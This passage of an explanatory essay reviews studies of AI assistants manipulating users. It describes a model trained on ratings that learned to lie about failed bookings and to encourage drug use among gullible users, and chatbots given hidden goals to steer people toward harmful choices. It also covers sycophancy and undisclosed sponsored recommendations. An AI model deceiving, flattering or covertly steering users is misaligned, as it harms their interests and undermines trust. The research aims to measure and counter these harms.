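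The test makes it less likely that the AI pushed many people into books they valued much less, since more of them should then have taken the dollar than in the search group. But it shows only whether someone valued a book at more or less than $1, so it can't detect a fall from $5 to $2. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average. The comparison also includes everyone in each group, even people who had resisted the AI and chosen an unsponsored book. With about 400 people per group, it could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

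The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive AI. At least one in eight of those who had kept the book now gave it up. The share fell by 3.2 points with the neutral AI and by 1.2 points with the search page, though the latter drop was not statistically significant.

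This resembles telling Ana the true chance that she will find the premium features useful, but it is a weaker test. Participants learned that someone had an interest in the recommendation, not which parts of it were wrong, so a reader who had come to expect a gripping plot could go on expecting one. Some of those who gave up their book may have done so because they resented the experiment, since the number keeping their book also fell among people whose AI had described every book neutrally.

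Researchers could test whether valuations changed by randomly giving people a neutral or a persuasive description of the same book and asking for the smallest sum they would accept instead of the book. They would also have to ask what people expected the book to be like.

### When one option is clearly worse

The sponsored books were selected at random, so choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used choices with better and worse answers. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

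Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the good option suited the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. The harmful ones were a product that cost too much, one whose subscription fees would exceed the budget over time, and a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

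Participants then discussed each situation with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was told to help the user. The manipulative version had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good option. The third version had the same scoring system and a list of psychological techniques, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. Participants rated every option out of 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted at least ten turns.

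| Version of the AI | Good option, before and after | Targeted harmful option, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | |
| Neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | 5.53 → 5.74 |
| Manipulative | 6.41 → 5.81 | 5.54 → 7.04 |
| Manipulative with techniques | 6.49 → 5.15 | 5.89 → 7.55 |
| **Emotional problems** | | |
| Neutral | 7.22 → 8.25 | 6.11 → 5.82 |
| Manipulative | 6.88 → 6.71 | 5.75 → 7.19 |
| Manipulative with techniques | 7.39 → 7.11 | 5.99 → 6.61 |

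For purchases, people's favourite option changed for the worse in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. These percentages include people who moved from one harmful option to another, so not all of them gave up a good choice. The statistical tests treated each person's three answers as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

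In the emotional problems, the manipulative assistant hardly lowered people's ratings of the good option. Most of the gap between the two groups after the conversation arose because the neutral assistant raised those ratings by about a point. People with the manipulative assistant were therefore worse off partly because they missed good advice.

Adding the list of techniques made no significant difference. Sabour and colleagues infer that a hidden goal is enough to steer people without special tactics, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The manipulative version without the list also had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them, so it could still have used tactics such as guilt or flattery.

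Most people described the manipulative versions as helpful. Among those discussing purchases, 13.2% of people who used the simpler version and 28.9% of those whose AI had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one.

This experiment has the clearest standard of the four for whether a choice serves the buyer's interests, because the researchers wrote down what each imaginary buyer needed and could afford. But because participants were judging products for someone else, it reveals little about whether AI changes what people want. Participants who rated the over-budget tracker higher may have misjudged it or decided that the imaginary buyer should spend more. Neither would mean that they had come to want an expensive tracker themselves.

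### Whether the effects would be as large in ordinary use

The rules of these experiments probably made people easier to steer than they would be at home. DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window, and Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to look up the books online. An ordinary shopper can read other reviews, so these rules removed the competition that Hayek expected to limit any one producer's influence. Participants in three of the four studies also had to continue for at least five or ten turns, while an ordinary user can leave as soon as a conversation feels pushy.

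Low stakes may have had a similar effect, since people have little reason to question advice about an imaginary purchase. In DeepMind's policy studies, explicit steering increased the share of people who switched sides by 18 points compared with the cards, but raised donations by an insignificant 3 points. In finance, however, people did invest more of their own bonus. Readers in the book experiment also believed they would receive the book they chose, and the persuasive AI still had a very large effect on them.

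Other features of the studies may have made the measured effects too small. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them from distress, but some of those people may be especially easy to manipulate. All four teams studied single sessions and did not check weeks later whether the effects had lasted. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may trust it far more than an unfamiliar chatbot, but may also have learned when not to trust it.

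Participants were paid volunteers, and some may have gone along with the AI because they thought the researchers wanted them to. This should matter less in comparisons between groups, as long as every group felt the same pressure. It is a bigger problem for results without a comparison group, such as the average shift of 16 points reported by Shen and colleagues.

Developers have released newer models since these experiments, so the exact percentages may be out of date. Newer models might persuade people more effectively, or refuse more often when told to manipulate them. But the main findings don't depend on a single model. The five models in the book experiment had similar effects, and when Shen and colleagues repeated their study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, beliefs moved by almost the same amount.

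*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its study, warns that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. In particular, these experiments can't show how often companies give their assistants hidden goals, but they do show how little effort it would take. Salvi and colleagues raised the share of people choosing sponsored books from 26.8% to 61.2% by changing the instructions they gave to publicly available models, without training a special model or collecting years of data about their readers.

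## Whether assistants influence users without being told to

In the experiments on steering, researchers gave the AI models their hidden goals. An assistant could also influence its users without being told to, if its training happened to reward answers that change people.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

This worry began with recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see next. If a company rewards such a system for clicks, the system can get more of them by finding things a person already likes or by making the person easier to please.

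In Bob's case, a system that looked several days ahead gained by converting him to conspiracy theories, despite a loss on the first day. A system rewarded for clicks could gain in the same way, although its instructions don't mention changing users.

Micah Carroll and other researchers in 2022, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans in 2023, showed in simulations that recommender systems can learn to change users' tastes. The researchers decided in advance how the simulated users' tastes would respond. The results therefore show that the incentive exists if people's tastes respond in that way, but not that real recommendations have changed anyone's tastes.

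### Training on users' ratings

Developers can train assistants on users' ratings in much the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the cycle several times.

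| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
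| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Only some real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first situation with 98% of users rewarding sound advice. The model still learned to encourage the other 2% to take drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate answers. It identified the 2% from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the notes left out these traits and the two groups differed in some other way.

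Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations, but in the booking situation the model stopped lying about the booking and more often discouraged the user from travelling.

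These users were simulated too, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. Williams and colleagues call the smoking situation unrealistic but argue that their results matter as long as a few real people give ratings like these. They also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on people's judgments taught models to mislead those people about factual and programming questions.

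A case involving real users followed in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

None of this is strong evidence that training on ratings leads assistants to change what people want. The users who asked about drugs already wanted them, and those who asked about tickets received false information. The smoking situation comes closest, because the users were undecided, but the model persuaded them by omitting facts. The experiment also hardly tests the long-term planning that the argument about recommender systems relies on, because the researchers trained the model mainly on conversations of one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges didn't clearly make the model more harmful, perhaps because the training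 became unstable.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Sycophancy is the best-documented way that assistants influence users without being told to. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 widely used models approved of what a user had done or was thinking of doing 49% more often than people did.

The 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. On a set of 3,027 requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time. According to The Decoder, the models' rates were between 38 and 55 percentage points higher. The average difference was 48 points, so models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

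These rates leave out replies that neither approved nor disapproved. A typical model took a side in only 885 of its replies to the requests for advice, or about 29%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

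Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read one AI-written reply. In a third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI either approved or disapproved of what the participant had done. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were when the AI approved than when it disapproved, on a scale from 1 to 7.

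| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply presented as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received approving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Neither the tone nor the supposed author of the answers significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People rated the approving answers 9% to 15% better and were more inclined to use the same source again.

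But all the comparison groups received disapproval, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers explain that people often took neutral answers as approval.

The results also don't show that people came to care less about their relationships. The approving answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who never hears why a friend was hurt may underestimate the hurt and see no need to apologise, even if they care about the friend as much as before.

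### Comparing flattery with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann, whose sycophantic chatbot still moved people away from their initial leanings, included a comparison group that received no advice. Each participant made ten decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

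The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Among people who decided alone, those leaning towards a higher number chose, on average, a number 1.03 standard deviations higher than those leaning towards a lower number. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap to 0.81. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about 1.00, which isn't significantly different from the gap among people who decided alone.

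Both studies therefore found that greater sycophancy leaves people closer to where they started. Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether consulting a sycophantic assistant is worse than consulting nobody. Their chatbot had an advantage, because the participant's first message usually described the whole decision. An assistant asked about a quarrel is given only one side of it, so it may have less to add that would offset the flattery.

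Some of the ten decisions had a correct answer, such as how much tax someone owes, so the chatbot could improve them only by changing participants' beliefs. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on these decisions. The gap shrank by a similar amount in decisions that depended on participants' own preferences, where the advice could have worked by changing either beliefs or preferences.

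The two studies also seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The findings are compatible if people prefer mild agreement to both criticism and heavy flattery. In that case, a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to stop at mild agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and there was no clear trend over time.

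*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with one designed to present several perspectives without taking a side. The effect in its title seems closer to a change in wants, because someone who finds friends more tiring may come to prefer the assistant's company. Stigler and Becker would probably say that friendship now takes this person more effort but their taste for companionship hasn't changed.

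### Moral judgments in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people let an assistant decide what is right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One of their categories, value judgment distortion potential, covers conversations where a user lets the assistant make moral judgments for them or decide what they value, so the assistant's values could replace their own.

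| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps users work out their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps control |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant |

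AI models classified the conversations to protect privacy. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the levels. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement.

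Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 2,100 conversations according to Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. An assistant that had 100 million conversations a day, a number the researchers use for illustration, would still have about 48,000 severe cases daily. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the moral verdict themselves, often about whether a partner was manipulative or whether they had been wrong in an argument. They seldom challenged the answer.

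### Why potential doesn't show that values changed

These levels describe what people asked and how the assistant answered, but don't measure what anyone valued before or after the conversation. Suppose a woman asks whether her partner is treating her badly, and the assistant tells her to leave him. She may already have decided to leave and want support, or she may ignore the advice. If she follows it, she may have learned to see his behaviour differently without changing how much she values respect or loyalty. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a judgment of someone's character can concern facts as well as values.

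They also use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations. They call a value judgment distorted when it fails to reflect those principles, which can happen without the principles changing. So even a confirmed case of distortion wouldn't necessarily mean that the person's values had changed.

The researchers searched separately for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user saying they regretted following the assistant's judgment. They found no such signs for value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn that this doesn't prove there was no distortion. They could see only one conversation at a time, and people who regret taking advice may not return to say so. More fundamentally, someone whose values have changed may have nothing to regret, so the search would miss people like Ben, who is happy with his premium plan.

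Users' ratings have the same weakness. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations with signs of actual value judgment distortion got a much lower share, which is unsurprising because regret was one of those signs. Users therefore give low ratings to influence they come to regret, but not to influence they are happy with. This fits the earlier calculation that training on satisfaction rewards an assistant for changing preferences.

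People who rate conversations may be unusual, and their ratings don't show whether users would have preferred a different answer. Instead of training directly on thumbs-up ratings, developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use it to score the assistant's answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial conversations that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgment. They generated 32 replies to each and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgment.

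### When a sponsor has something to gain

Advertising gives the assistant's provider a more direct interest in what users choose. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it, so the models had some instruction, though not an order to persuade users.

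In the main test, a simulated user asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and how the model described it. The last two columns of the table include only the replies that mentioned one.

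| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Described the sponsored alternative more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% | 98% |

Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often and hardly ever praised it unfairly, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights from any model, but leaving out the sponsorship still matters because users who don't know about it have less reason to discount the recommendation.

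Wu and colleagues also varied the commission from 1% to 20% of the price, and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They estimated how each model weighed the company's commission against the burden on the user, measured as the extra cost of the higher price as a share of the user's wealth. Most models responded to the burden, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. They behaved more like employees following a vague suggestion from the company than like sellers trying to maximise revenue.

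Telling models to act only in the customer's interest made many of them recommend the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often after this instruction, in many cases more than 90% of the time. In a separate test with a predatory lender as the sponsor, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender's loans 71% of the time when asked a relevant question.

No real customers took part, so the study measures what models recommend, not what people buy. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that people follow persuasive recommendations, but the models in that experiment had explicit instructions to persuade.

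### Expensive recommendations without a sponsor

Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Sponsorship may not fully explain this difference. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, no seller paid for a recommendation and nobody told the models to consider wealth, but 8 of the 13 models suggested more expensive options to richer users.

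In that study, simulated users with different backgrounds made identical requests for flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The models could read the users' profiles or emails. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest difference, recommending flights that cost $198 more on average to richer users than to poorer ones, and insurance that cost $284 more a month. On average, the models suggested flights costing $85 more to rich users and $51 less to poor ones than they did without any personal information.

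This isn't necessarily harmful, since a richer traveller may prefer a direct flight or a better seat. The clearest failures came when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, and its responses rarely disclosed that it had used criteria besides price. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was only about $20. A specific price limit nearly eliminated the difference for most of the more capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

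Hiding financial information from the models also removed most of the difference, but hiding other details, such as the user's job, often didn't, and sometimes made it larger. The models seem to have acted on estimates of how much users would value comfort, which is different, at least at first, from changing how much users value it. Travellers might later grow used to the comfort, as Ana might to the premium features, but an experiment with simulated users and single requests can't test this.

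## Whether disclosure, competition and rules correct the distortion

The three views of Ben's purchase lead to different remedies. If persuasion works only by informing or misinforming people, telling them about the seller's commission, correcting false claims or letting them ask a rival assistant should undo most of the damage. Ana, for example, would go back to basic. If the conversation changed what Ben wants, these remedies may not change his mind, because he has no false belief to give up. If he had no settled preference before he asked, there is no earlier preference to restore, and we can only control how the assistant influences him.

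Even Ana wouldn't recover everything, since ignoring a biased assistant doesn't give her the honest advice she could have had.

### Warnings during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually detailed kind of disclosure. In the study, 488 people in the US discussed an everyday question with an AI model that had a harmful hidden goal. If someone asked about managing their money, for instance, the model might push them towards high-risk decisions. Everyone talked to the same manipulative model, but about half also saw warnings from an interface called DISARM.

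After the chatbot's third reply, these participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure it had just used. A small tag also appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might affect them and which hidden goal it might serve.

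Participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. On average, ratings moved 15.3 points towards the model's goal among those who saw no warnings and 3.3 points among those who did. Participants had picked from topics on which they gave low ratings at the start, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again. This should affect both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may account for some of the 3.3-point rise among those who saw warnings.

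It is less clear whether the warnings helped people judge advice or just made them distrust it. Nobody saw DISARM while talking to an honest assistant, so we don't know whether false alarms would have made people reject good advice. People's confidence in their answers rose almost as much in the warned group (10.7 points out of 100) as in the other group (11.2).

DISARM also had access to information that ordinary users wouldn't have. The model wrote down its tactic and hidden goal before each reply, and the interface based its warnings on that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two human raters agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels matched theirs hardly more often than they would have by chance. A provider that earns a commission has little reason to publish its assistant's plans, so someone would have to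 force it to publish them or build a much better detector.

### Why a label may do less than an explanation

These results look much better than those for "Sponsored" labels, which didn't significantly reduce how often people chose the books an AI was promoting. One likely reason is that a label reveals only that someone has an interest in the sale, while DISARM showed people which sentence was pressuring them and for what purpose. It also interrupted them once to make sure they noticed.

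An interface can highlight only words that are on the screen. DISARM can highlight flattery or false urgency, but the book-selling models often persuaded readers by describing the other books briefly and flatly, leaving out praise. To expose this, an interface would have to show the reader a fair description of those books.

The experiments also measured different things. Participants in the DISARM study rated a belief, while readers chose a book, and a belief can weaken without changing a choice. Warnings lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than they lowered their intention to follow its advice. A sponsored book may be good, so a reader who notices the label can reasonably choose it anyway. The estimate for labels was also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

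Disclosure can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. In their own study, participants who saw the warnings simply continued the conversation in 40.5% of their messages. They disputed what the AI said in 28.4% and challenged its motives in only 4.6%.

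The DISARM experiment tested almost only the information channel, because participants rated how true something was. But the same kind of warning might help Ben by telling him that the assistant had played on his fear of falling behind. If he has a meta-preference against being influenced that way, this might give him a reason to distrust his new weight of 30. He might still want the features just as much. Researchers could test this by warning some users and then asking both warned and unwarned users how much they would pay for the features if useless ones would be refunded.

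### When rival assistants compete

We could let users choose between several assistants with different biases instead of warning them about one biased assistant. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked when this would work as well as having one assistant perfectly aligned with the user.

Their model extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion to conversations with several providers. Each provider commits to a rule for how its assistant will respond, much as a company does when it releases a finished AI model. The user, Alice, knows these rules and talks to the assistants before choosing an action. Each provider cares about what she chooses, and its interests may differ from hers.

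The main condition is that some mixture of the providers' aims comes close to Alice's own. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for how good action *a* is for Alice when the state of the world is *y*, and *U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*, *y*) for how good it is for provider *i*. There must be non-negative numbers *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>*k*</sub> and a constant *c* such that, for every action and state,

|*m*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *y*) + … + *m*<sub>*k*</sub>*U*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*,

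where *ε* is a small allowed error. No single provider has to be close to Alice. In the paper's example, several assistants advise a doctor, and each wants patients to get good treatment but also favours drugs from its own sponsor. Because each drug has only one maker, these biases cancel when we average the assistants' aims, leaving the doctor's aim.

The earlier example of users who have either a 0.6 or a 0.2 chance of finding the premium features useful shows why this helps. Suppose one assistant's provider receives 8 whenever a user picks premium, and a rival's provider receives 8 whenever a user picks basic. Both also count the user's gain or loss as their own, and each user takes advice from whichever assistant gives the better average result.

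| What users hear | User's average result | Provider paid for premium | Provider paid for basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful, so all stay on basic | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| As much false encouragement to buy premium as wary users will accept | about 0 | about 5.3 | about 2.7 |
| The truth | +1 | 5 | 5 |

Neither dishonest outcome can last, because one provider can raise its score by offering honest advice, which users will prefer. If users hear nothing useful, the provider paid for premium can go from 0 to 5. If they hear false encouragement, the provider paid for basic can go from 2.7 to 5. The average of the providers' scores is always the user's result plus 4, so when users could be doing better, at least one provider would gain from giving them the best advice.

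But if both providers earned their 8 from premium, the biases would no longer cancel. Both would score 5.3 from false encouragement and only 5 from honesty, so neither would have a reason to change. So having many assistants doesn't help much if the same sellers pay all of them. The model also assumes that providers care what Alice does no matter which assistant she uses. A provider paid only for sales made through its own assistant would have an extra reason to win her over.

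Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result:

- If a perfectly aligned assistant could teach Alice which action is best, she does as well in every equilibrium as she would with that assistant. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its own rule.
- If Alice reports her views truthfully and sometimes makes mistakes in choosing, she still does nearly as well, provided a perfectly aligned assistant could teach her roughly how good each action is.
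- If she tests all the assistants and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any further assumption about what the assistants know.

They also used survey data to check whether the condition is realistic, and found that a mixture of language models' opinions matched people's opinions more closely than any single model's did. This is encouraging for political questions, but it doesn't show that companies' commercial interests cancel out, because the survey didn't measure what the companies earn.

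### Competition with personalised assistants

A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the model to many users who want different things. It compares providers that can use a different rule for each user with providers that must use the same rule for everyone.

In this model, personalisation protects users, even though a seller who knows a user well can target that user's weaknesses. Suppose each provider's aim can be split into separate parts for each user, and a mixture of the providers' parts for any one user comes close to that user's own aim. Then every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information all the providers share. This is because providers compete for each user separately, so misleading one user gives a rival a chance to win that user.

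The same condition isn't enough when a single rule applies to everyone. A provider may withhold information that some users need because it would lead others to do things the provider dislikes. The paper constructs a case where the assistants reveal essentially nothing useful. A stronger condition, that some providers' aims are mixtures of users' aims, can prevent this if further assumptions hold. In tests on survey data, the stronger condition was harder to satisfy.

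Both papers treat what users want as fixed. Alice's function *u* is the same before and after she talks to an assistant, so providers can influence her choice only through what she believes. The theorems therefore apply to users like Ana. They don't cover the case where a provider can raise the weight Ben puts on the features.

Whether competition also protects Ben from changes in his preferences probably depends on when he chooses his assistant. If he chose before any conversation, knew how each assistant would affect him and judged by his weight of 20, he would avoid one that would make him buy premium at a 0.4 chance. But people often try several assistants and keep the one they like best. If Ben did this, competition for satisfied users would favour whichever assistant raised his weight most, just as training on satisfaction ratings would.

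A provider could also meet the papers' condition by changing what the user wants instead of its own aims. If it made Ben want premium as much as the seller wants to sell it, their interests would match, and he would get excellent advice on satisfying his new preference. Rival providers might limit the change by influencing him in different directions, as Hayek expected of competing producers, but neither theorem shows that they would.

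### Training an assistant to leave wants alone

Developers could instead try to remove an assistant's incentive to change its users. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this for recommender systems in their 2022 paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first use records of past behaviour to train a model that predicts how users' preferences would change under a new system. They then penalise the system for moving those preferences too far from a path they consider safe. In a simplified form, the system tries to maximise

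the sum over time of (engagement − *λ* × distance from the safe preferences),

where *λ* (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The safe preferences could be the ones users started with, or the ones they would have developed without interference from the system. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users but still kept them engaged.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt suggested a different approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, also from 2022. Designers first mark some parts of the world, which could include a user's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that the system shouldn't use them as a means to its goal. They then reward the system only for effects that don't pass through those parts. In training, the system gets the score it would have received if the user's preferences had developed as they would under some default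 behaviour, so it gains nothing by changing them.

The table shows both methods applied to an assistant that earns a commission of 3. The penalty is 0.6 for each point by which the user's weight differs from 20, which is also the default weight for the path-specific score.

| What the assistant does | Commission | Commission minus penalty | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an honest 0.4, and the user stays on basic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
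| Falsely says 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raises the weight from 20 to 30 at a chance of 0.4 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Gives an honest 0.6, which also raises the weight to 26 | 3 | −0.6 | 3 |

Both methods remove the reward for changing Ben, but they treat side effects differently. In the last row, the user should buy premium even at the old weight, so the advice is good. Under the penalty, the assistant scores higher by saying nothing, which would leave the user worse off by an average of 2, judged by the old weight. The path-specific score rewards the advice and ignores the change in the user's weight. An assistant trained on that score has no reason to change people deliberately, but it may still do so by accident, and the score does not discourage that.

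Neither method stops the assistant from lying to Ana. Designers could mark beliefs as delicate too, but then the assistant would have no reason to tell a user with a 0.6 chance that premium is worth buying. We usually want assistants to make users' beliefs more accurate, so the two channels need different treatment. Designers would have to combine either method with a separate reward for accuracy.

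Both methods also need a baseline. For the penalty, designers have to decide which preferences count as safe. If their baseline were a human salesperson who would have raised Ben's weight to 24, the assistant could raise it to just over 25, make the sale and incur a penalty of only about 0.6. For the path-specific score, they have to choose a default behaviour and estimate the preferences it would lead to. If Ben works out what he wants only when someone asks, each default may produce a different weight, and none of these is the weight he would have had if left alone.

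A further problem is that these methods cost a commission-earning provider sales. It would probably need some outside reason to use them.

### What the rules forbid

Google DeepMind tracks manipulation as a dangerous capability in its most advanced models. One threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that people could misuse to manipulate others and cause large-scale harm. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold, Google must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It can consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, since its own release might then add little risk.

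The company introduced the threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A change in what people want would therefore count if it changed their behaviour and the harm was severe enough. But the threshold, which King calls exploratory, is for deciding what to do about a whole model, and it doesn't forbid an assistant from influencing Ben.

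OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes much closer to his case. It forbids an assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI and uses almost the same example. In it, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but is short of money and has simple needs. The assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough, without urging an upgrade. Another rule forbids steering users in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively.

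These rules restrict the assistant's purpose, so they apply whether it changes what users want or what they know. One rule directly protects a want by barring an assistant from building a relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human contact. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither entry mentions a change to the rules on manipulation. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document containing these rules.

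The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 includes protections for users that businesses using the model can't switch off. By default, Claude must not deceive users in ways they would object to or that could do real harm. It also must not psychologically manipulate them against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. The rule against manipulation can cover a change in wants as well as a false belief. But whether it applies to Ben depends on whether buying premium was against his interests, and that again depends on which weight we use.

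Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans can apply even if nobody intended to distort behaviour. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

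The table applies these rules to Ana's false figure and to a truthful but relentless appeal to Ben's fear of falling behind.

| Rule | The false 0.6 told to Ana | The appeal to Ben's fear |
|---|---|---|
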